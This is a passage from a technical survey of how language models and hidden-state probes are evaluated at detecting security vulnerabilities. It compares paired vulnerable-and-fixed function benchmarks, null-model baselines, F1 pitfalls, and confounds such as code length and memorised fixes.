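A steady score on newer code suggests that memorised fixes aren't the main reason for a model's success. It doesn't prove this, because newer vulnerabilities may be easier, which could hide the loss of an advantage from memory. A drop is just as ambiguous. REVA's probe did worse on newer code, but memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop, because all of PrimeVul is probably older than the model's cutoff.

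Many of the comparisons are also small. *SEC-bench* (2025) used 15 vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 15 from after it. One model did 6.7 points better at repairing the newer ones and another did 6.7 points worse, a difference of one vulnerability in each case. With groups this small, only a gap of more than about 30 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

*SEC-bench* goes by the date a CVE number was reserved and *JavaVulBench* by the date the CVE was published, but the fix often comes first. It can then be in a model's training data even if the CVE dates from after the cutoff. The median gap between a patch and its advisory is 25 days, according to the study of security patch detection. Developers also don't always state the cutoff, and Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer Qwen3's from its release date and technical report.

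If programmers fixed a vulnerability after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have trained on the fixed version, but the vulnerable version may have been public for years. In every pair where the model did train on the vulnerable version, the label then coincides with whether the model has seen the code. Long-lived flaws are especially likely to produce such pairs. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' data, bugs that were in the training data without their fix had survived for an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 4,735 for bugs where neither version was in the training data.

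Researchers can use pairs from before and after the model's training cutoff to test whether a direction tracks familiarity. In the older Java pairs, the fix was more often the familiar version, while in pairs from after the cutoff only the vulnerable version can be familiar. A direction that mostly tracked familiarity in the older pairs would therefore tend to rank the newer ones the wrong way round. If a direction ranks both sets correctly, familiarity is a poor explanation for its success.

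VulSpot's monthly updates supply recent pairs for such tests, but only 337 of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in its chronological C and C++ test set are from outside the Linux kernel.

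## Scoring models on both sides of a fix

A detector can score well on single functions by relying on confounds such as length or project. The fixed version of a function usually has the same traits, so such a detector will flag that version too. Testing the detector on both versions exposes its reliance on confounds.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran such a test on six detectors, five of them from a public leaderboard. They trained each one on Devign, then tested it both on Devign's own test functions and on the vulnerable ones among these paired with their fixed versions. Average accuracy fell from 65.7% on the test functions to 43.4% on the pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The 43.4% is doubtful because the detection and false-alarm rates in the same table imply about 55%, but neither figure is much better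 than guessing. Risse and Böhme also trained detectors on pairs, and these averaged 59.8% on new pairs.

### F1 and PrimeVul's paired test

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its F1 score. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall ($R$) is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

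Here $TP$ is the number of vulnerable functions flagged, $FP$ the number of safe functions flagged, and $FN$ the number of vulnerable functions missed.

Ding and colleagues used their PrimeVul dataset to show how much F1 depends on the test data. StarCoder2-7B trained on Big-Vul had an F1 of 68.3% on Big-Vul's test functions but 3.1% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 on PrimeVul only to 18.1%. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was about 97% with either training set, because fewer than 3% of the test functions are vulnerable and the model labeled nearly all of them safe. PrimeVul has cleaner labels than Big-Vul, fewer duplicates and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, so the drop in F1 probably has several causes.

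To separate the flaw from everything around it, Ding and colleagues also scored models on pairs. The model receives one side at a time, so it can't compare the two, and each pair has one of four outcomes:

- *Correct:* the model flags the vulnerable side and clears the fixed side.
- *Both flagged:* the model calls both sides vulnerable.
- *Both cleared:* the model calls both sides safe.
- *Reversed:* the model clears the vulnerable side and flags the fixed side.

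Pair-correct is the share of pairs in which a model labels both the vulnerable and the fixed version correctly. StarCoder2 scored 2.3% after training on PrimeVul, and labeled both versions safe in 88.3% of pairs. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, scored 12.9% and labeled both versions vulnerable in 54.3% of pairs.

GPT-4 usually gave both sides of a pair the same answer, but when its answers differed, they were right more often than not. Of the 564 pairs, it got 73 right and reversed 47, and coin flips would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. This is more favourable to GPT-4 than the conclusion of Ding and colleagues, who compared its result with the 22.7% that random guessing achieved and judged that it did no better than a guess.

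### How other benchmarks form their pairs

Risse and Böhme built the VulnPatchPairs set for their test. They took the FFmpeg and QEMU functions labeled vulnerable in Devign and used the recorded commit identifiers to retrieve the version of each function after the commit. The set therefore inherits Devign's labels and their problems.

*Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) built PairVul from fixes for CVEs in the Linux kernel. It dropped a pair if a later commit reverted or changed the fixed function, which reduced the set from 4,667 pairs to 4,314. Few other collections check the fixed side. The paper trained three detectors on PairVul, and their accuracy on its test pairs was between 50% and 54%. One of them, LineVul, had reached 99% on Big-Vul. The PairVul scores may still be slightly too high, because when a fix changed several functions, one could go into the test set and the others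 into the training set.

A third set, JitVul, includes the code around each function. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) builds it from 879 CVEs in PrimeVul, with at most ten per CWE. JitVul supplies the whole repository at the fix commit as the fixed version, and at the last earlier commit that edited the function as the vulnerable version. That earlier commit stands in for the one that introduced the flaw, which is harder to identify.

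SecLLMHolmes is much smaller. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) wrote 24 of its pairs by hand, three for each of eight CWEs, and took the other 15 from CVEs published in 2023. They chose recent CVEs so that the models couldn't have trained on them. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, they report that all eight models they tested often flagged code that had already been fixed. Renaming functions or variables also led even the most advanced models to wrong answers in 26% of cases.

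Pair scores are comparable only if the model receives the vulnerable and fixed versions separately. *TREAT* (2025), a general test suite for code models, presents both versions of a PrimeVul function together and requires a label for each. A model that always labels exactly one version as vulnerable, chosen at random, would get half of those pairs right on average.

### A null model that ignores the code

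A model's score depends partly on how readily it flags code of any kind. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measure this with a null model that flags every function with the same probability $p$, whatever the function contains. Since it decides about each side independently, the outcomes have these probabilities:

$$\text{both flagged} = p^2, \qquad \text{both cleared} = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{correct} = \text{reversed} = p(1-p)$$

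For each pair, the null model flags the vulnerable side with probability $p$, misses it with probability $1-p$, and wrongly flags the fixed side with probability $p$. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

The more functions the null model flags, the higher its F1, up to 67% when it flags everything, but its pair-correct is then zero. Pair-correct also depends on $p$, with a maximum of 25% when the null model flags half of all functions. However, the null model is always as likely to reverse a pair as to get it right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. Their net score is zero for the null model at every $p$.

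OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 88.4% of the functions in their main test, which makes it easy to compare with a null model that flags equally often:

| | Null model, $p$ = 0.884 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| Both cleared | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Correct | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Reversed | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Net score | 0 points | 9.2 points |
| F1 | 63.9% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.2 and the null model have similar pair-correct scores, but GPT-5.2 reversed far fewer pairs. It gave different answers to the two sides in only 13% of pairs, and it labeled both sides correctly in about 85% of those.

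F1 hides this almost completely. For any model that flags a share $p$ of the functions in a set of pairs and has a net score of $d$, the definitions above give

$$F_1 = \frac{2p + d}{1 + 2p}$$

For GPT-5.2, $2p$ is 1.768 and $d$ is 0.092, so the numerator comes almost entirely from the model's tendency to flag functions. On a set of pairs, accuracy is a better measure because flagging more functions doesn't raise it by itself. It equals $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$, or 54.6% for GPT-5.2.

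### What 68 models answered

Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions: 1,756 from PrimeVul, 1,408 from ARVO and 2,541 that they extracted from CVE fix commits. The main test used 1,000 of these pairs, half of them from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program.

They tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on the 1,000 pairs. They also tested seven models through online services, on these pairs and on samples from the five released benchmarks. They gave each model one function at a time and asked whether it contained "a memory-safety or security vulnerability". The model had to begin its answer with a verdict in a fixed format. They collected three answers per function and used the majority verdict.

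| Model | Functions flagged | Correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 68% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 48% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 60.8% |

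GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table but only the fifth-highest net score. Pair-correct can also mislead. It ranks Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, above Claude Opus 4.8, even though Qwen3-8B has a lower net score. Qwen3-8B reversed about six times as many pairs as Claude Opus 4.8, so luck probably explains many of its correct pairs.

Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both sides (1 would mean identical rankings). Its rank correlation with pair-correct was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.46. Choosing a detector by its F1 on such data would therefore mostly mean choosing the one that flags the most code.

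For 37 of the 68 models, the net score on the 1,000 pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of these models flagged almost everything and others almost nothing. With 1,000 pairs, the test could easily miss a real effect of a point or two, so these models may still be slightly sensitive to the fix. Of the other 31 models, one scored below zero and 30 scored 3 to 22 points above it.

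Of the 68 models, 64 also differed from the null model by giving both sides of a pair the same answer more often than independent decisions would produce. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both sides determines the verdict. That is a fair description of most pairs, but it's too strong for the 30 models that also responded to the fix.

Size and specialisation mattered less than one might expect. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, had a net score of 20.5, close to Grok 4.3's. Seven models that their developers had tuned for security work scored between −3 and 4 points.

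The method of extracting verdicts also had little effect on most models. Using another language model to extract them, instead of reading the required first line, changed pair-correct by a median of 0.1 points. The exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. It wrote "vulnerable" for both sides of 99% of pairs, even when its explanation suggested the code was not vulnerable. Its pair-correct rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18% when other models judged the explanations. The researchers used only one prompt, so they don't know how much its wording matters.

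### Why the scores are low

Wrong labels set an upper limit on pair-correct, because even a perfect detector would give the same answer to both sides of a pair that contains no flaw. For PrimeVul, where around 90% of the labels are right, the limit is far above every score. VulnPatchPairs should be much harder, because Ding and colleagues found only 36% of its labels correct, although Risse and Böhme had confirmed 68 of 100 in Devign, its source. The seven models in the table averaged about 12% pair-correct on both datasets, however, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

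The models might be weak at this kind of work. On PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4 got 12.9% right in 2024, and the seven newer models got between 7% and 18%, a small change for a period in which models improved greatly at other programming tasks. The net scores show somewhat more progress, from 4.6 points for GPT-4 to 14 for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1, though the prompts weren't the same. Stronger models also score higher than weaker ones when researchers grade the explanation as well as the verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite results on another set of pairs, OpenVul, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22.5% under such grading and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 7.5%. A small model is less likely to describe the flaw correctly by luck than to get a pair right by luck.

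A third possibility is that, for many pairs, the text the model receives doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the code is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues found that a function's own text is rarely enough to settle this. Comparing two versions is easier, but the model is never shown both together. People find the task hard too. In a user study by Du and colleagues, participants judged code with 60% accuracy unaided and 77% accuracy with generated explanations of similar past flaws. Nobody has measured how well people do on the pairs in the 68-model test.

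The prompt may make this worse because its question covers any vulnerability, while the label "fixed" refers to a single CVE. A model that flagged a repaired function for a second flaw, like the one in libplist's `parse_string_node`, would be correct but scored as wrong. This could explain some of the pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but not those in which it cleared both.

To test whether missing context is the problem, Yildiz and colleagues ran GPT-4o on JitVul in three set-ups: with the function alone, with up to five related callers and callees added to the prompt, and as an agent that could look up callers, callees and definitions. They ran each set-up with a basic prompt and with one that added worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

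| Pair-correct for GPT-4o | Basic prompt | With reasoning and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| With related functions | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Agent with lookup tools | 17.6% | 18.9% |

The lookup tools helped a great deal with the basic prompt, but so did asking the model to reason without any context. When the prompt included both reasoning and examples, the context added only about one point. The worst set-up, GPT-4o with the function alone and the basic prompt, had the highest F1 of all, at 66.0%. Lbath and Amini also found that context had limited benefit on PrimeVul. A model's direct yes-or-no verdicts were still at chance after they added a description of likely threats, a static analyser's findings and details of the surrounding code to the prompt.

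Context may matter more for models that can use it better than GPT-4o did. Yildiz and colleagues read the answers and found that models often missed the cause of the flaw in the vulnerable version, then speculated about problems with the check added in the fixed one. Including callers in the context doesn't help much with that kind of mistake.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear probes that ranked most pairs correctly for models whose answers were near chance, so the function's text does contain usable information. This result doesn't show whether the probes respond to the flaw or to the patch.

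### Systems that take several steps

Several research systems score better by splitting detection into steps. Du and colleagues had a language model summarise past CVEs, recording what the code was for, what caused the flaw and how the fix worked. For a new function, their system retrieves summaries of code with a similar purpose and prompts a model to check whether the function has the same cause and lacks the same fix. Its pair-correct score on PairVul was about twice that of the best detector they compared it with.

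Other systems use several model calls to analyse one function. VulTrial stages a debate between agents in the roles of a courtroom, VulAgent proposes possible flaws and then tries to confirm them against the project's code, and VulTriage adds descriptions of relevant CWEs and of how data moves through the function. Lbath and Amini list the published results on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, and reran two of the systems with the open model GLM-5.3-Flash:

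| System | Model | Correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, published | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 11.5% | 7.1 |
| VulAgent, published | GPT-4o | 26.6% | 10.1% | 16.5 |
| VulTriage, published | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 6.7% | 27.1 |
| VulAgent, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | 14.3% | 8.7% | 5.6 |
| VulTriage, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 18.4 |

Lbath and Amini could not replicate VulTriage's published result. In the rerun, it still scored higher than most single answers, but only slightly. Grok 4.3 on its own had a net score of 14 on a sample of PrimeVul's pairs. VulTriage took a median of six minutes per function in the rerun, and VulAgent took almost an hour.

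Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a published result far above all of these, from a 2026 system that reaches 64% pair-correct on the same 435 pairs. The system first writes a contract for the code, which is a statement of how the code ought to behave. If that result is correct, many more of the pairs are decidable than the other scores suggest. After the trouble with VulTriage, it would be sensible to wait for an independent rerun before relying on it.

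Pair scores also leave out the ordinary functions that make up most of a real program. *PatchCon* (2026) describes a detector trained to tell PairVul's vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. It does better on pairs, but its developers haven't yet tested how often it raises false alarms on whole files or repositories. False alarms can make a detector useless in practice. When Ding and colleagues allowed StarCoder2 to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, it missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones, even after training on PrimeVul.

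A function-only test is quite different from the work current agents do. According to Lbath and Amini, agents can now find real vulnerabilities by running analysis tools, exploring the surrounding code and testing hypotheses, much as a security expert would. An agent that suspects an unchecked value can look for a caller that passes a bad one, build the program and try an input that should make it crash. A crash would give the agent evidence that it could not get from the function's text alone. A model that gets only 11% of isolated pairs right may therefore still find many flaws when it can work with a whole project.

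## Probes trained on fix pairs, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several teams have trained probes on the hidden states of models that barely distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code in their answers. The probes usually distinguished the two better than the models' answers did, and the researchers conclude that models hold information about security that their answers don't show.

In most of these comparisons, the probe learns from dozens or thousands of labelled examples, while the prompted model gets a handful at most, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the extra labels.

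### One probe per weakness

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trains a linear probe for each of the nine CWEs in the SVEN pairs, using 50 to 150 functions per CWE. Each probe's input is the hidden state at the last token. The researchers trained probes on every layer and kept the probe with the smallest loss. They compared the probes with the same models' yes-or-no answers to a prompt containing two vulnerable and two safe examples.

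| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answer | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, code only | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, examples in the prompt | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network probe, examples in the prompt | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The 14B model scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, only because 27% of its answers were unusable and counted as errors. About 55% of its usable answers were correct.

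The probes seem to have been tested on only 90 functions, ten per CWE, since their accuracies for individual CWEs are all multiples of 10% and the F1 scores fit that size. With so few functions, the 7B model's 79% could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 86%, still far above the accuracy of its prompted answers. The prompted percentages don't fit ten functions per CWE, so they probably come from a larger set. The researchers drew the functions at random within each CWE and don't mention keeping pairs or projects together.

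The probes did better on Python. With the 14B model, they labelled 37 of 40 functions correctly for the four CWEs whose functions are mostly in Python, and 37 of 50 for the five whose functions are mostly in C or C++.

### Probes for complexity

*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to make vulnerability detection models smaller. The probes predict two measures of a function's complexity, not whether it is vulnerable. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through the function, and Halstead difficulty depends on the variety of its operands. The researchers find the layer where the probes work best, remove the layers above it and fine-tune the rest to name the CWE in a piece of code. They removed 8 of the 24 layers of BERT, an older language model, and 13 of the 18 layers of Google's Gemma with little loss of accuracy.

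The best pruned model identified the correct CWE 86.9% of the time. That model had been fine-tuned, so its accuracy isn't evidence about what the original model represented. The labels are also doubtful. PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions, but LPASS lists tens of thousands of PrimeVul functions under a CWE and counts only those without one as safe. Many of the functions LPASS counts as vulnerable must therefore be ones that PrimeVul marks as safe.

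LPASS is still relevant to fix pairs because it relies on hidden states carrying information about complexity. A fix that adds an `if` raises the function's cyclomatic complexity by one, so complexity is another confound that a probe trained on fix pairs could pick up.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, because each one contributes to representing many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate these properties. It turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $c$ that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

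$$c = \sigma(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. Training finds the matrix $M$ and the constants $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,S(c)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises having many nonzero entries, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $c$ is called a feature, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable property.

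*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) applied existing autoencoders to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. For GPT-2 Small, the autoencoder turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features. The study used pairs of buggy and fixed Java functions from three collections. The bugs were ordinary ones, not specifically security flaws. In one bug, the program added a slash to a database address even when no database name followed it.

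The researchers used a random 80% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. In the training data, they found the features whose values differed most, on average, between the buggy and fixed versions. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on those features alone.

The best F1 scores were 89% on GitBug-Java, 76% on Defects4J and 67% on a set of artificial bugs. Three fine-tuned language models and classifiers based on word frequencies scored lower. However, GitBug-Java has only 90 bugs, so its test set had about 36 functions. The 67% on the artificial bugs is no better than the score from flagging every function. The researchers didn't train a probe on the raw hidden states, so the study can't show whether the autoencoder helped. They caution that autoencoders trained on untrained models can produce features that look just as meaningful,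 which suggests that some features reflect superficial patterns in the text.

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders with a plain linear probe, but they tested single functions instead of pairs. They used the hidden state at the last token and reported scores as Matthews correlation coefficients.

| CodeLlama-7B | Big-Vul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw hidden states | 0.388 | 0.153 |
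| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.626 | 0.179 |
| Autoencoder also trained on the labels | 0.787 | 0.238 |

The ordinary autoencoder's small advantage on PrimeVul depends on the measure. It found 29% of the vulnerable functions, and 14% of its warnings were correct. The linear probe found 70%, but only 6% of its warnings were correct. The linear probe does better when accuracy on vulnerable functions and accuracy on safe functions are averaged, scoring 73% compared with 63%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how readily each method flags code. The autoencoder trained on the labels scored highest, but it partly learned to detect vulnerabilities itself, so its score is weaker evidence of what the language model had already represented.

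### Unseen weaknesses in Python

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested whether a probe can recognise types of weakness that were not in its training data. The practical motivation is that a company can't inspect the hidden states of a closed coding agent, but it can run an open model over the agent's code and probe the open model's hidden states.

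Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five open models, using SVEN's Python pairs, which cover path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. For each model, Wiryadi tried different layers and four ways of combining the tokens: the last token, the average, the maximum of each dimension over all tokens, and a maximum based on windows of 16 tokens. Wiryadi chose the best layer and method by cross-validation, keeping each project within one fold. The plain maximum worked best for four models and the window version for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. The chosen layers ranged from 7 to 21.

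The probes correctly labelled 72% to 77% of 152 SVEN functions from projects outside the training data, compared with 49% to 52% for the models' prompted answers. The harder test used PatchEval, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Wiryadi selected 147 Python vulnerabilities whose fixes changed a single function and whose CWEs did not appear in the training data. The table shows the within-pair ranking accuracy for the probe and for each model's probability of answering "yes" when asked if the code was vulnerable.

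| Model | Probe | Prompt without examples | Prompt with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

All five probes did significantly better than chance. They beat step-by-step prompting by 3 to 16 points, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 pairs, the test could easily miss a real difference of ten points. The probes' lead was significant for three models over prompts with no examples, and for four models over prompts with a few examples.

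DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is well below chance, so its answers did separate the vulnerable and fixed versions, but usually the wrong way round. Reversing them would have ranked about 66% of pairs correctly, more than the probe did. Knowing to reverse them would have required labelled data, which the probe had for training.

The written verdicts were much less informative than the probabilities. The models gave both sides the same verdict in 90% to 97% of pairs without examples, and in 72% to 86% after reasoning step by step. Across all the prompts, they labelled both sides correctly in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The probe's 61% to 67% is better compared with the results from the probabilities, where the gap is smaller, because yes-or-no verdicts can easily be the same for both sides and probe scores almost never are.

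Some of what the probes learned was specific to the types of weakness in their training data. On 169 PatchEval vulnerabilities of familiar types, the two Qwen models' probes ranked 76% and 80% of pairs correctly, about ten points more than on the full set of 234 unfamiliar ones. For the other three models, the difference was three points or less.

Probes for the weaknesses found mainly in C and C++ scored at chance in preliminary runs. Wiryadi does not establish whether the language, the number of samples or the type of weakness was responsible. The language is probably not the whole explanation, because Melo and colleagues ranked up to 87% of SVEN's C pairs correctly in a 2026 study.

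Wiryadi reports no baseline using length or word counts. This matters particularly for probes that take the maximum over all tokens, because a longer function gives each number more chances to reach a high value. If the fixed version is usually longer, such a probe could partly be measuring length.

### Labelling one function at a time

In REVA, Lbath and Amini use a probe for the harder task of labelling a single function. The language model processes the function and its context (likely threats, a static analyser's warnings and the surrounding code) once, without generating any text. REVA then takes the hidden states of only the function's tokens at four layers, between 38% and 85% of the way through the model. An attention probe, a small network that learns how much weight to give each token, combines these hidden states into one risk score. Lbath and Amini trained the probe on PrimeVul's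 3,789 training pairs, penalising both wrong labels and scoring a fixed function above its vulnerable version. In the test, the probe scored each function separately.

| Model | Accuracy | Pair-correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% | 20.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% |

When Lbath and Amini asked the same models for a direct verdict on the same prompts, accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower, barely above chance. REVA also compares well with multi-step systems. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it had a net score of 20.0 points, compared with 18.4 for the rerun of VulTriage, and took about one second per function instead of six minutes.

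Removing the repository context lowered accuracy on the validation set by 1.0 point, and reducing the prompt to the function alone lowered it by 1.9 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Because PrimeVul's functions are short, Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions. Replacing the attention probe's weighting with a plain average over the tokens lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that the useful information is concentrated in a few tokens.

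The probe still gave both sides of a pair the same label most of the time. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it did so in about 75% of pairs, a rate similar to that of the written verdicts in Wiryadi's step-by-step test. The probe therefore shares this weakness with written answers. When REVA's labels differed, they were correct about nine times in ten.

Lbath and Amini take the low rate of reversed pairs as a sign that the probe detects the vulnerability itself and not surface features that the two versions share. Shared features can't explain the low rate, but features that the fix changes could, since a probe that responded to added checks would also produce few reversed pairs. Lbath and Amini report no length or word-count baseline that could test this.

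### Why ranking a pair is easier

A direction can rank most pairs correctly even when no cut-off separates vulnerable code from fixed code. To estimate how much accuracy this costs, suppose the vulnerable side of pair $i$ scores $c_i + \delta_i/2$ and the fixed side scores $c_i - \delta_i/2$. Then $c_i$ is the level that the two sides share, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between them. To rank the pair correctly, the probe only needs

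$$\delta_i > 0$$

To label both sides correctly with a cut-off $t$, it needs the cut-off to fall inside the gap:

$$|c_i - t| < \delta_i/2$$

The labels will therefore often be wrong if the shared level varies a lot from pair to pair.

The results of Melo and colleagues suggest how much the shared level varies across pairs. They averaged activations over all tokens and computed a difference-of-means direction from 1,618 pairs of C functions. On held-out pairs, its ranking accuracy was 87% to 88% at most layers of the model and 70% at the last. Their best AUROC for single functions was 0.648. If this AUROC and the 87% to 88% accuracy described the same score, and the shared level $c_i$ and the gap $\delta_i$ were normally distributed, the standard deviation of the shared level would be about 1.8 times the average gap.

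Under those assumptions, the best cut-off would label about 61% of single functions correctly and both functions correctly in about 22% of pairs. REVA's results are very close to these figures. The match is partly luck, because the models, data and probes were all different. But it shows that 88% in one paper and 60% in another can reflect a signal of similar strength.

Cichoń and Dmitruk avoided the problem by scoring several methods the same way on the same 1,000 pairs. Their linear probes used hidden states averaged over all tokens, with no project in both the training and test data. For six models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The written verdicts were correct for 50% to 57%, with ties counted as coin flips, and the probability of "yes" for 45% to 55%. A trained add-on that answers questions about a model's hidden states did no better, at 43% to 52%. This is the clearest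 evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the answers, but it doesn't yet show that the information concerns security, because choosing the shorter version did better than any of the probes.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The studies differ in nearly everything that affects a score.

| Study | Test | Tokens | How the test data were separated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
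| *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* | Single functions, Python and C/C++ | Last | At random within each CWE | 69% to 82% accuracy |
| Wiryadi | Pairs, Python | Maximum | New dataset and new CWEs | 61% to 67% ranked correctly |
| Lbath and Amini | Single functions, C/C++ | Learned weights | By date | 59% to 60% accuracy |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Pairs, C/C++ | Average | By project | 81% to 82% ranked correctly |
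| Melo and colleagues (2026) | Pairs, C | Average | Pairs kept together | 87% to 88% ranked correctly |

The 82% in the first row is the share of single functions that the probes labelled correctly after training on the same CWEs, while the 82% in the fourth row is the share of pairs that the probe ranked correctly in projects new to it. Wiryadi's 61% could well be the more impressive result, since those probes had no training examples of the weaknesses in the test.

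The choice of task can also change a probe's results. Melo and colleagues trained probes on vulnerable functions alone to tell one CWE from another. The median AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.648 for telling vulnerable code from fixed code. The type of weakness is easier to recognise because it often goes along with what the code does. For example, a function open to SQL injection builds database queries, which helps a probe identify the CWE but doesn't help it tell the function from its fixed version, which builds them too.

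The best way to combine tokens isn't settled either. In Melo and colleagues' results, the choice changed AUROC by 0.117, and averaging did best. REVA's learned weights beat the average, Wiryadi's selection favoured the maximum, and Shan and colleagues used the last token because they found that averaging diluted the signal. A probe may therefore score low because of a poor choice of tokens, even if the information is elsewhere in the hidden states.

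## Whether probes read the flaw or the patch

Fixes share habits, such as adding a check, so a probe that had learned only those habits would still rank most new pairs correctly.

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* that a classifier trained only on classic code metrics detected vulnerabilities as well as state-of-the-art language models did. When they changed a metric's value, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

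Some edits can distinguish between possible explanations for a probe's success. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to the Python library NumPy for CVE-2021-33430. In the paper's simplified version, the fix moves a check on the number of array dimensions ahead of the code that needs it. Both versions contain the same statements in a different order, so a probe can't identify the vulnerable one by its length or number of checks. The table shows which version three imaginary probes would score as more vulnerable.

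| The edit | Probe that detects flaws | Probe that counts checks | Probe that measures length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing check | Old version | Old version | Old version |
| Moves a check to the right place | Old version | Neither | Neither |
| Removes the dangerous code | Old version | Neither | New version |
| Adds a check unrelated to any flaw | Neither | Old version | Old version |

If most of the pairs in a dataset are like the first row, all three probes will have high scores.

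### Patches that add code and patches that remove it

Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for these habits in the 1,000 pairs on which their probes had outperformed the models' own verdicts. Across 67 models, the probe at the best layer ranked 76% to 83% of pairs correctly.

They compared this with three simpler methods:

- *Shuffled labels.* Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels ranked 42% to 50% of pairs correctly, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.
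- *Word frequencies.* A classifier that used only how often each name and symbol occurs ranked 73% correctly. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing is therefore available without a language model.
- *Length.* The fixed side is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, which is why always choosing the shorter side beats every probe. (The main text of the paper gives 91% for this rule, which doesn't match the paper's own count.)

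To test whether the probes relied on length, Cichoń and Dmitruk grouped the pairs by how much the vulnerable and fixed versions differ in length. They also looked separately at the 125 pairs in which the fix shortened the function.

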